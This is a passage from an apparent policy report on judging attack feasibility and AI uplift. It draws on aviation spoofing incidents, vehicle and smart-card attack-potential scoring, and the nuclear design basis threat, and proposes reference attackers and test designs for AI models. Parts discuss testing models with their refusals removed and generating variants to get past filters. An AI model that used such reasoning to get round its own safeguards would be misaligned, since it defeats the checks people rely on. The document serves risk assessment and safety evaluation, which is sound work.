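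A few weeks later, in early March 2025, airliners near Washington received false collision alerts that no attacker had caused. The alerts included ten resolution advisories and led to three abandoned landings, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). The FAA traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment, which it said had operated outside agreed limits. *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the interference affected at least a dozen flights. The Secret Service denied testing such equipment on 1 March, the day of the alerts, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

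Because of interference, certified equipment on aircraft in service warned of traffic that wasn't there, and crews took evasive action. This is relevant to the last steps of the attack chain, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could reproduce the laboratory result.

### Satellite navigation: a known weakness becomes routine

Airliners use GPS and similar satellite systems for position and time. The signals are very weak when they arrive, so a stronger transmitter can block them (jamming) or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Engineers had long understood this weakness, but *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) reports that interference became a regular problem for aircraft only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Armed forces usually aim the interference at drones and missiles, and airliners happen to fly through it.

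Latvia's air traffic service has counted cases in the country's airspace, which bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026) reported:

| Period | Cases of GPS interference |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 342 |
| 2024 | 820 |
| 2025 | 1,276 |
| January to April 2026 | 379 |

The 2025 figure is 49 times the 2022 figure. The count for early 2026 is 5% lower than for the same months of 2025, so the growth may have stopped there. Finland received 1,704 reports in 2025 and 421 in the first two months of 2026, a faster monthly pace than the 2025 average.

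Interference affects about 900 flights a day worldwide, according to an estimate Benoit Figuet, who runs a tracking service, gave Hunt in April 2026. It still happens well beyond the war zones. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

Totals for GPS interference are hard to compare across sources because some count events and others count affected flights, and one transmitter can affect many flights. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* gives an ICAO count of 36,253 interference events over 21 months and another group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

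Most of the harm so far has been delay and extra work. Pilots can navigate with other instruments, and both Figuet and the president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that the problem was manageable. But false positions can spread to aircraft clocks, weather radar and the system that warns of terrain ahead. Crews sometimes switch off false terrain alarms, and the FAA has warned that pilots who lose trust in a safety system may respond differently to its alerts.

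Interference also contributed to at least one fatal accident. In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny, in Russia, and failed twice to land in fog. It turned back, lost its main controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin later said that Russian air-defence missiles had caused the crash. Figuet told Hunt that interference had stopped the aircraft from landing where it should have, though he does not consider it the primary cause of the crash.

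The collision-avoidance and satellite-navigation cases show two ways a feasibility judgement can become outdated. For TCAS II, researchers learned to do something they had previously been unable to do. For satellite navigation, armed forces probably had the equipment all along, and the war gave them a reason to use it. In the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts therefore rose much more than each attempt's chance of success. An assessor who looked only at technical difficulty would have missed this change. Santamarta similarly warned in 2022 that an adversary's intentions can change overnight while its capabilities stay the same.

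In November 2026, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* explained that the FAA lacks tools to detect some of this interference as it happens and investigates only after someone reports it. Officials cited budget constraints. Spoofing near Dallas contributed to more than 230 delayed departures in 2022, so the FAA can depend on after-the-fact reports even when interference is disruptive.

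### What success in a simulation says about an AI model

Evaluators also test AI models in simulated environments, including the networks used for Claude Mythos Preview. A success shows that the model can complete certain steps against the protections the testers included. To judge the danger to a real product, we also need to know what they left out, such as a newer software version, a filter elsewhere in the network or a person who can intervene.

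Suppose a model takes over a simulated flight-management system, and the manufacturer replies that the same attack fails on the certified one. The reason for the failure should determine what happens next:

| Why the attack fails on the product | What the attacker still needs | Sensible next test |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists only in the simulator | A flaw in the real software | Give the model the real software in a secure laboratory |
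| A filter blocks this technique | A variant that passes the filter | Let the model try many variants |
| A one-way link blocks all data from that network | Another route, or physical access | Check that the link is truly one-way, then examine the other routes |
| The crew can override the system | A crew that notices too late | Repeat the attack with pilots in a flight simulator |

The filter deserves particular attention because a model may be able to produce many variants with little effort. If each variant has an independent 2% chance of passing, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, however, and if the filter defeats a whole class of attack, all 100 may fail for the same reason. Testers therefore have to let the model try repeatedly instead of calculating its chance of success from a small per-attempt probability or dismissing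 it after one failure.

An independent laboratory should run these tests where the stakes justify the cost, because the AI developer has an interest in how capable or safe its model appears, and the manufacturer in how secure its equipment appears. The laboratory would need access to the equipment and to the model without its usual refusals. If the model could still refuse, a failed attack might show only that it had declined to help.

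Even a model's success on certified equipment would not establish uplift. Specialists have already demonstrated the attack on TCAS II, so a model that reproduced it would add little for a team with their skills. It could greatly help someone who has the radio equipment and can get near an aircraft but lacks the expertise. If the main obstacle is getting to the right place at the right moment, the model would help much less.

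## Attack scoring for smart cards and road vehicles

How much an AI model helps with an attack depends on what the attacker lacks. Security evaluators list the resources an attack requires, give points for each, and add them up. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher score means a less feasible attack. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, whose public counterpart is Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

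Carmakers use a version of this score under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Where UN Regulation No. 155 applies, a manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks of a new type of vehicle to get it approved. The score serves much the same purpose as aviation's level of threat, but its point values are easier to find.

### Five factors and four feasibility bands

An assessor first describes the path an attacker would take from initial access to the harm, then scores what the whole path requires. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give the example values from ISO/SAE 21434:

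| Factor | What the assessor estimates | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find a weakness, develop the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Skill and experience | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | How closely the manufacturer guards the necessary information | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
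| Window of opportunity | Type and duration of access to the target | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | How hard the tools are to get | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke tools 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The assessor then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

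Published copies of the table differ. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the version used by EVITA, an earlier vehicle-security project. That version gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months, and it splits the top feasibility band in two at 9 points. Its other point values match the table above. A vehicle study from November 2026 also matches the table wherever the two overlap, but none of its attacks takes longer than a month, so it does not show which six-month value is right.

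ISO/SAE 21434 does not require the use of attack potential and gives two other methods as examples. One rates attacks only by how close the attacker must get, and every attack that needs physical access is rated "very low". The other uses a formula from CVSS, a common system for scoring software flaws. Breier and Hou calculated that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 on that formula, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Because a physical attack is always rated very low under both methods, neither can show that an AI model has made one more feasible.

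### Two attacks with the same score

Attack potential can show this, but only if we look beyond the total. Consider two invented attacks that both start at 34 points. Attack A takes an expert up to six months, but the rest is fairly easy to arrange. Attack B takes a proficient person only a week, but it needs strictly confidential information, access that is hard to get and several specially built tools. Suppose an AI model shortens the work and replaces some of the skill in both cases:

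| | A without AI | A with AI | B without AI | B with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 18 | 34 | 30 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | Very low | Very low |

The model takes 16 points off attack A and only 4 off attack B, even though it removes all of B's time and expertise points. The two starting scores alone give no reason to test the model on A before B. The example doesn't depend on the disputed value for six months. If that value were 10 points instead of 17, attack A would start at 27, which still rates as very low feasibility, and would still end at 18.

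Before testing any model, an assessor can add up an attack's points for knowledge, opportunity and equipment alone. If the sum is 25 or more, the attack will stay in the lowest feasibility band however much a model helps with time and expertise. The sum is 30 for attack B but only 11 for attack A, so a model that removed all of A's time and expertise points would make it highly feasible.

The calculation assumes that a model doesn't affect the other three factors, but sometimes it will. If a model could work out B's confidential information from public sources, B would fall to 19 points, which is medium. A model could also remove an equipment barrier if it could write the software an attack needs. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, allows evaluators to count complex analysis software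 as bespoke equipment if nobody can buy it.

### When recorded data replaces design secrets

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (Ud din and Ahmed, November 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires secret knowledge of the vehicle's design. In the simulation, an attacker sends false position readings to a car's lane-keeping system, and the readings stay plausible while the car drifts out of its lane. The study compares an attacker who has the manufacturer's design data with one who has only recordings of normal traffic on the car's internal network. The second attacker fits a standard statistical model to the recordings and uses it to predict what normal readings would look like.

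Both attackers pushed the car 1.25 metres off course, when 0.9 metres was enough to leave the lane. Both kept it out of the lane for about 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds of the attack. Ud din and Ahmed set seven monitors to raise false alarms on 1% of normal readings. During the attack, no monitor flagged more than 2.4% of readings from the attacker with recordings, or 2.2% from the attacker with design data. Losing the design data therefore cost the attacker almost nothing, but the scores were very different:

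| | With design data | With recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |
| Feasibility | Low | High |

The attack that needs no confidential knowledge scored 13 points lower than the attack with design data, which raised feasibility by two bands and the risk value from 3 to 5, the maximum. Only 7 of the 13 points come from the knowledge factor. If time and expertise had stayed the same, the total would have been 14, which is medium feasibility and a rise of one band. The other 6 points come from the judgement that a proficient person could do the statistical work within a week, while the attack with design data would take an expert up to a month. That judgement seems reasonable for a routine method, but ud din and Ahmed did not time any attackers.

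The result is also limited because it comes from a simulation. The simulated car weighed 380 kilograms and travelled at about 20 kilometres an hour. Both attackers already had access to a network that did not authenticate its messages, and could overwrite one of the network's signals. A production car may have protections that the simulation left out, an issue that also arose in the aircraft disputes.

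The statistical tool was not a language model, so the 13 points don't measure uplift from one. But they show that an assessor should ask whether an attacker could infer a secret from easily recorded data. If so, the secret offers much less protection than its 7 or 11 points suggest, and a model that is good at data analysis could remove that protection.

### How far to trust the numbers

Opportunity is the factor that assessors apply least consistently. According to Breier and Hou, one group of industry critics found that analysts understand it very differently, and another found that it fails to separate remote attacks from physical ones. Published assessments also measure it differently. The EVITA version counts the hours of access and the number of targets an attacker needs. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), which rates 35 papers on attacks against the cameras of self-driving cars,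 uses the distance between attacker and victim. It also leaves out elapsed time, one of the factors an AI model is most likely to reduce.

Even with an agreed definition, the score depends on who the attacker is. Breier and Hou score access as 0 (unlimited) for someone who attacks their own car or buys the same part second-hand, and as 10 for a stranger who would have to remove a part from someone else's car and put it back unnoticed. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that a software update is genuine. A person repeating the published attack scores 11 (high feasibility) as the car's owner, 15 (medium) as a workshop mechanic and 21 (low) as a stranger. The first person to develop the attack, with unlimited access, scores 27 (very low). The same attack on the same component can therefore fall in any of the four feasibility bands, and if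 the harm is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4.

The edges of the bands and levels are somewhat arbitrary too. The feasibility bands for high, medium and low are 14, 6 and 5 points wide. The time scale is more uneven, because the points jump from 4 to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. Suppose an attack needs a proficient person, public information, moderate access and standard equipment. At 30 days it scores 11 and its feasibility is high, but at 32 days it scores 24 and its feasibility is low. An AI model that saved those two days would appear to provide large uplift, while one that cut the work from five and a half months to five weeks would appear to provide none. An assessor measuring uplift should report the time saved as well as the points.

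A more basic objection is that adding scores makes less sense when every resource is indispensable than when an attacker can trade one resource for another, as when an expert finishes sooner than a beginner. An attack that needs strictly confidential information and nothing else difficult scores 11, which rates its feasibility as "high", but anyone who cannot get the information cannot carry out the attack. No single factor is worth enough points to put an attack in the "low" band by itself.

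Averaging has the same flaw. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapted the vehicle standard to attacks on AI assistants that read a user's email and calendar. They score six factors from 0 (hardest) to 3 (easiest) and take the mean. An attack that scores 3 on five factors and 0 on the sixth averages 2.5, which counts as "very likely" on their scale, even if the 0 means the attacker must know how the assistant works internally.

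Some scoring rules treat indispensable requirements better. When an attacker needs all of several steps, EVITA's method rates the combination by its least feasible step. This is a cruder version of multiplying probabilities along an attack chain. Under ENISA's rule for single factors, a smart card gets the highest resistance rating if any one factor makes an attack "not practical", whatever the other scores add up to.

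Breier and Hou compare two attack paths one factor at a time instead of adding the factors together. They say one path dominates another if it is no harder on any factor and can do at least as much harm. For example, an open service port that reveals a secret key dominates a laboratory attack that extracts the same key by measuring a chip's power use. Dominance is a helpful way to think about the baseline. An AI model that made the laboratory attack easier would add nothing while the port stayed open, because attackers would use the port. Once the manufacturer closed it, the laboratory attack might become the easiest path left, and the model's help could start to matter.

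The five factors also omit the chance that someone detects the attack. Ud din and Ahmed tested four cruder attacks that also drove the car out of its lane, and all four got the maximum risk value of 5, as did the attack built from recordings. Their monitors caught the cruder ones easily. For instance, flooding the system with random values requires only 1 point of attack potential, but one monitor flagged 99.9% of the false readings. A model that helped an attacker avoid detection could therefore do a lot of damage without lowering the attack-potential score. Ud din and Ahmed suggest multiplying by the share of false readings that the best monitor misses, which leaves the attack built from recordings at 4.91 and cuts the random one to 1.01.

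### Finding an attack and repeating it

The first person to break into a type of smart card may need months in a laboratory, but someone following their instructions may need only an afternoon. ISO/IEC 18045 gives one score for the whole effort. Smart-card evaluators give separate scores for developing the attack and for repeating it, because the organisations that rely on certified cards need to know how much effort an attack will take once somebody has published a script for it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, describes the same split, and ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* uses it for other certified hardware.

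Identification covers the work of creating an attack and demonstrating that it succeeds. ENISA assumes that identification ends with a script, which gives step-by-step instructions for the attack. Exploitation is the work of repeating the attack on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this using the script. Evaluators score each part with its own table of points, then add the two totals. They also replace the disputed window of opportunity factor with the number of cards an attacker needs, which is much easier to agree on.

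Here is an invented attack, scored with ENISA's values. In the last column, an AI model helps a proficient person find it in less than a week:

| | Finding it | Repeating it | Finding it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month, 5 | Under a day, 3 | Under a week, 2 |
| Expertise | Expert, 5 | Proficient, 2 | Proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, 2 | Public, 0 | Restricted, 2 |
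| Cards needed | Fewer than ten, 0 | Fewer than ten, 0 | Fewer than ten, 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 3 | Specialised, 4 | Specialised, 3 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 9 |

Without AI the attack scores 15 + 9 = 24, so the card resists attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential, the second of four levels. With AI it scores 9 + 9 = 18, and the card resists only "basic" attackers.

The drop from 24 to 18 applies to one person who finds the attack and then carries it out, so it understates the effect when many people use the same model. Suppose finding an attack takes an expert 90 days and repeating it takes one day. A hundred people working separately would need a total of 9,100 days. If one of them found the attack and shared the script, they would need 190. A model that has worked out an attack once can give the same instructions to everyone who asks, which has much the same effect as publishing the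 script.

ENISA calls full sharing a worst-case assumption because rival criminal groups that attack cards for profit may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption becomes more realistic if each group can get the script from the same model, because the groups then don't have to cooperate.

The split also helps identify when a model adds little. If a script is already public, the baseline includes it, so a model provides uplift only by helping someone repeat the attack, not by helping them find it. In the example, a model that allowed a layman to follow the script would save just 2 points.

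The damage a shared script can do depends partly on the card's design. If every card contains the same secret master key and an attacker extracts it, ENISA gives no points for exploitation, because the script already includes the key. A single discovery then compromises every card. An attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile when keys are shared across the whole system, whereas one that takes a week per card is impractical if each card has its own key and the issuer blocks lost cards within days. Issuers can therefore limit the harm from AI-assisted discovery by giving every card its own key, without restricting any model.

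ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate finding an attack from repeating it. Breier and Hou propose rating vehicle attacks for a follower who repeats a known method, unless evidence shows that the work has to start again on each vehicle. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time to learn a method. Under their rule, the attack on the update check would score 11 for the car's owner instead of 27.

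Assuming that someone has already found the attack is prudent when designing a car, but it is a poor way to measure what AI adds. Under that assumption, a model that finds the attack for the first time appears to make no difference. A decision about restricting the model needs separate scores for finding the attack and for carrying it out.

### Scoring an attacker who has an AI model

None of the studies or guidance discussed here scores the same attacker with and without a general-purpose AI model. Nassi and colleagues study a related subject, but the AI assistant in their work is the target of the attacks. Ud din and Ahmed compare two sources of information. The reductions in the 34-point example above are invented.

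ENISA's method can keep up with new tools. Under its guidance, evaluators are expected to revise the tables from time to time as computers get more powerful and equipment gets cheaper. The method classes equipment mainly by price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. When someone invents a new type of attack, the time and skill spent inventing it count towards the score only until a date set by the certification authorities, who then assume that other attackers know the technique.

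Authorities could treat AI the same way and stop giving points for work that widely available models do well. This would keep certificates realistic, but a developer deciding whether to release its next model would still need the score from just before the release.

The reductions also need evidence. Under Breier and Hou's rule for hardware, a component gets no credit for resisting an attack until a suitable evaluation supports the claim. The rule would transfer well to AI, where an assessor could not count a lack of expertise as a barrier until tests had shown that the model fails to supply the missing expertise.

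ENISA's definitions suggest how to design such a test. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust the settings that a manual describes, while an expert can adapt a technique to a new target or invent a new one. So the test should give proficient people a target for which the published procedure doesn't quite work, and compare those who have the model with those who don't. If the model enables them to adapt the procedure, the expertise score in the vehicle table falls from 6 to 3, and the hours they take determine the time score.

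Some of the testing has to happen in a laboratory with real equipment. Under ENISA's definitions, some tools take so much practice to operate that using them counts as expert work even when the attack itself is simple and well documented. A model's written advice may not replace that practice, and a test done entirely on a computer would not show whether it does.

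## The reference attacker in nuclear security

An attack can be easy or almost impossible depending on who carries it out, so a feasibility screen has to specify the attacker. Nuclear regulators do this in advance by writing an official description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers a site must be able to stop. It covers the attackers' numbers, skills, equipment and help from insiders.

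The reference attacker is deliberately set below the worst attack anyone could mount. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the US version is the threat that plants must be ready for "to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advises governments on nuclear security, wants protection that works "without being overdesigned", according to its *Design Basis Threat Helps Strengthen Physical Protection Systems*. US plants must prevent attackers from disabling vital equipment, but they don't have to defeat them, because defeating them might take offensive tactics that the law forbids private guards to use.

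### From intelligence to an official attacker

The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out a method, though it doesn't bind governments:

1. Intelligence agencies, police, the regulator and others collect information about possible adversaries and discard whatever isn't credible. They keep credible capabilities that nobody has demonstrated yet.
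2. They identify the adversaries who could cause an unacceptable release of radiation, and then those who might want to.
3. They group similar adversaries into types. The attributes of each type must be able to occur together in reality, so assessors can't simply give the largest group the best weapons.
4. They adjust the types for policy reasons. Caution about gaps in the intelligence tends to raise the assumed capabilities, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them.
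5. They tailor the description to particular sites and take comments, and the responsible authority makes the final decision.

Four invented adversaries show how the filter works:

| Adversary | Result |
|---|---|
| Protesters with bolt cutters | Excluded, because they could not cause a serious release |
| Six armed extremists with explosives and a contact inside the plant | Included |
| A criminal gang with the same weapons and no known interest in nuclear sites | Probably included, because the IAEA urges caution about excluding capable groups on motive alone |
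| A foreign army's special forces | Left to the state, because they are too strong for a plant's guards |

Assessors may not exclude an adversary on the grounds that a site's existing security would stop it. The IAEA's reason is that if the official description left that adversary out, the operator could later remove the measures that stop it.

The last row of the table reflects a division of responsibility between the state and the operator. The state chooses a level of capability above which it, rather than the operator, has the main duty to protect the site. It must include attackers above that level in its own contingency plans, and the operator may still have to help. An adversary can therefore be missing from the final description because it is too weak, has no motive or is too strong, and someone who reads only the description can't tell which.

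### The US description

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants in the US, has had a design basis threat since the late 1970s. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who are well trained, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to reach. They may enter in several groups through different entrances, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an insider who supplies information or joins in the violence. The rule also covers cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land and water.

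The public version doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. Plants get these details in confidential documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that the agency can update those documents without changing the rule, as long as the updates stay within the rule's wording.

The NRC added vehicle bombs to its description of the attacker after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. After the September 2001 attacks, it expanded the description again in an April 2003 order. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to write a new rule and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and threats from the air. The rule took effect in April 2007.

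The staff who prepared the 2003 revision had very little intelligence about threats to nuclear plants, so they reasoned from attacks on other targets. For each weapon or tactic, they considered what kind of group had used it, how often, whether in a stable country or a war zone, and how well guarded the target was. They also considered how easily others could get it. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group was more likely to be caught before it could attack. That reason is a proper feasibility judgement because it concerns an obstacle the attackers face.

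Several members of the public later objected that the rule did not require plants to defend against 19 attackers, the number who took part in September 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that one official report described four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four coordinated teams. If the hijackings were separate, the average group had fewer than five members. The right number depends on whether several teams would attack one plant together. The commission's staff thought that teams would not necessarily do so, but had little evidence either way.

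### Industry comments and the 2003 revision

In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to federal agencies, state governments and the nuclear industry. The NRC asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and what it would cost. The staff who analysed the intelligence also received the replies, and they did both jobs at the same time. GAO compared the objections of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, with what happened next:

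| | NEI's objection | Staff's final advice | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size; police would probably detect it; some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Cut to the size NEI proposed | Accepted the advice |
| Certain weapons | Too expensive to defend against; typical of an enemy of the United States | Removed several | Removed two more |
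| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but said that checks on employees could reduce the likelihood |

The phrase "enemy of the United States" comes from a 1967 regulation that excuses plants from defending against such an enemy. NRC officials said the regulation originally addressed a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

NEI estimated that defending against a violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff. Across all 65 sites, the staff alone would cost $325 million a year. NEI put the industry's spending on all security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at a little over $1.2 billion.

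NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO found that the staff had made changes the industry recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that the process created an appearance of industry influence, but it did not establish that the influence was real. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian told Congress that the review detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence". POGO, a non-profit that campaigns on government oversight, had been raising concerns for three years, and its claim goes further than GAO's evidence supports.

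The staff explained the smaller bomb by saying that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. The matter is hard to settle because only the first reason is evidence about attackers, while the second is about whether a plant can practically keep such a bomb at a distance.

The commissioners' removal of two weapons is a clearer case, because the staff had strong evidence for including them. Investigators had found one in caches inside the US, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The decision document gave no reason for removing them. In written comments, one commissioner called the weapons representative of an enemy of the United States. Another agreed that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against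 them. A commissioner who wanted to include both told GAO that he supported one of them because he thought the defence was affordable. So cost influenced the argument for including a weapon as well as the arguments for leaving weapons out.

The Department of Energy, which also has facilities to protect against sabotage, included several weapons in its design basis threat that the NRC left out of its own. NRC staff recommended including some of these weapons in the threat for sites that store material usable in a nuclear bomb. It makes sense to protect such sites more heavily, and the NRC argued that thieves need greater capabilities than saboteurs because they also have to get out. But the differences suggest that a design basis threat partly reflects how much protection a regulator thinks a site should have.

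### The Commission's reply

The NRC rejected any suggestion that its decisions were arbitrary. It said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' judgement, and that their voting record explained their decisions well enough. To act quickly after September 2001, it had consulted the industry while still analysing intelligence, but it had since gone back to drafting first and consulting afterwards.

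The need for speed is a fair explanation for the overlap, but the voting record is a weaker defence because GAO had read it and found that individual commissioners applied different criteria. GAO replied that it wanted only general criteria, so that others could understand the decisions even though the details had to stay secret.

GAO later marked its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had assigned the initial evaluation of outside comments to another branch, which directly addresses the problem. On the criteria, GAO pointed to the 2007 rule, which clarified that the 1967 exemption was aimed at attacks that typically only foreign military organisations could carry out. The clarification helps define an enemy, but it doesn't settle how much weight the commissioners should give to cost.

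### Deliberate aircraft impact

The attacks of September 2001 showed that terrorists could crash an airliner into a building, and the plotters' original plan had included nuclear plants among its targets. In 2004 the Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC to require reactor shields that could withstand a jumbo jet. The commissioners approved the new rule five to none in January 2007, but it did not require protection against a deliberate hit by a large aircraft.

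AviationPros' *Nuclear Agency* (2007) reported the government's view that making plants crash-proof was impracticable and that the military was responsible for preventing attacks by aircraft. According to The Washington Times (2007), the NRC also thought existing measures, such as radiation protection and evacuation plans, were enough to protect the public if an aircraft hit a plant. Plants already had to limit the effects of large fires and explosions, whatever the cause.

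These may be good reasons, but none makes the attack less feasible. If the military is responsible, we need to know how likely it is to intercept an aircraft in time. If the existing measures are sufficient, engineers should be able to show how much radiation would escape. Leaving aircraft out of the design basis threat doesn't establish either of these things, and it doesn't mean that terrorists can't carry out the attack.

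### Counting the cost twice

An assessor can easily confuse what an attacker can do with what a defender can afford. This distorts the test for whether a restriction is worthwhile, p × e × L > C. Suppose an attack that would cause $1 billion of harm (L) has a 10% chance of happening (p), and a defence certain to stop it (e = 1) costs $60 million (C). The expected harm is $100 million, so the defence is worth buying. Now suppose the assessors know that the defence is expensive and, perhaps without noticing, lower their estimate of p to 5%. They have then counted the cost in both p and C, so the expected harm falls to $50 million and the defence no longer seems worthwhile.

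The error can also be hard to discover later. The NRC tests plants with mock attacks, which do find weaknesses. In one exercise the attackers destroyed three of their four targets, and the plant agreed to add locks and move its guards. But the mock attackers normally use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the official description, so a plant could pass every required exercise without anyone learning how it would cope with a weapon that the commissioners had removed.

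One commissioner suggested a better approach. He supported requiring sites to defend against the larger vehicle bomb but would have let the NRC exempt those without enough land to do so. The official estimate of the threat would then have stayed the same, and each exemption would have identified a site with a known weakness.

### A reference attacker for AI

An AI developer that designs its own tests has a stronger version of the industry's conflict of interest. It chooses the imaginary attacker and also bears much of the cost of any restriction, and a weak attacker can make a model look safe. A published reference attacker would remove that choice. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons already fixes the attacker's skill (a novice) and the tools at the baseline (those of 2021). A fuller description for cyberattacks might look like this, with invented values:

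| Attribute | Reference attacker |
|---|---|
| People | Three |
| Skill | Working programmers who have never found a new software flaw |
| Budget | $20,000, including computing |
| Time | Three months |
| Inside help | None |
| Other AI models | Every model available to the public on a stated date, including open-weight models with their safeguards removed |

Two developers who tested against this attacker could compare their results, and the last row would prevent either from choosing a convenient baseline.

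But AI would need more than one reference attacker. A nuclear plant that can stop a strong group can usually stop a weaker one, so a single description near the top of the range is enough. Uplift, however, can be larger for weaker attackers. Suppose a model raises an expert team's success rate from 90% to 92%, and the three programmers' from 10% to 40%. A test with only the expert team would find an uplift of two percentage points and miss the programmers' uplift of thirty. Some AI safety cases already divide attackers into tiers for this reason.

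The IAEA's rule about existing defences gives another reason to test a model with its refusals and filters switched off. Otherwise a developer could find no uplift because its filters worked, conclude that the capability was harmless, and remove the filters.

A government body with access to intelligence is better placed than a developer to write the description. Developers should still contribute, because they can see attempted misuse of their own models and know what safeguards cost. They should send their views on cost to a different office from the one that assesses attackers, following GAO's recommendation. The attacker's general attributes could be public, as in the US rule, and the sensitive details shared only with vetted evaluators.

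The description would also need frequent revision. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if events change the threat. The skill and budget rows might stay accurate that long, but the list of available models would be out of date after the next major release. An authority could keep the list in a separate document that it can update quickly, as the NRC does. But it would have to move faster than the NRC did after September 2001. The NRC ordered some interim security measures early on, but took more than 19 months to revise the description, and plants then had another 18 months to comply.

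The division of responsibility is harder to copy, because a state can send soldiers to a nuclear plant, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack could be anywhere, and many would have no security staff. A developer might reasonably say that it cannot be responsible for stopping a foreign intelligence service. But before the authority leaves such an attacker out of the developer's tests, it should name the agency that will be responsible for stopping the attacker and check that the agency can do so.

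## Published criteria for restricting AI capabilities

Even with an agreed reference attacker, a developer needs a rule for deciding which test results justify a restriction. Three published approaches can lead to different decisions about the same capability. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell proposed conditions for restricting a capability. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry proposed a way to estimate whether anyone would misuse one. OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains the criteria the company applies to its own models.

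### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell's "misuse chain" lists the points where someone could intervene to limit misuse. A person first acquires the capabilities they need, from AI and elsewhere, and then carries out the misuse. This causes harm by some route, and others can then respond. An attack chain instead lists what the attacker must do.

In spear phishing, an attacker poses as a trusted contact in a message written for one victim. An AI developer can make its model harder to use for this, and a mail provider can catch the message before the victim reads it. Police can prosecute the attacker, and a bank can refund the victim. US law lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks their own reason to invest in security.

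Anderljung and Hazell generally expect later interventions to be more precise, because more facts are available by then. For example, the developer may see only a request for a persuasive email, but the mail provider can check whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts. Restricting the capability itself makes more sense when defence is hard and punishment comes too late, as in their example of nuclear weapons. Few defences work against these weapons, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so states try to keep others from getting them.

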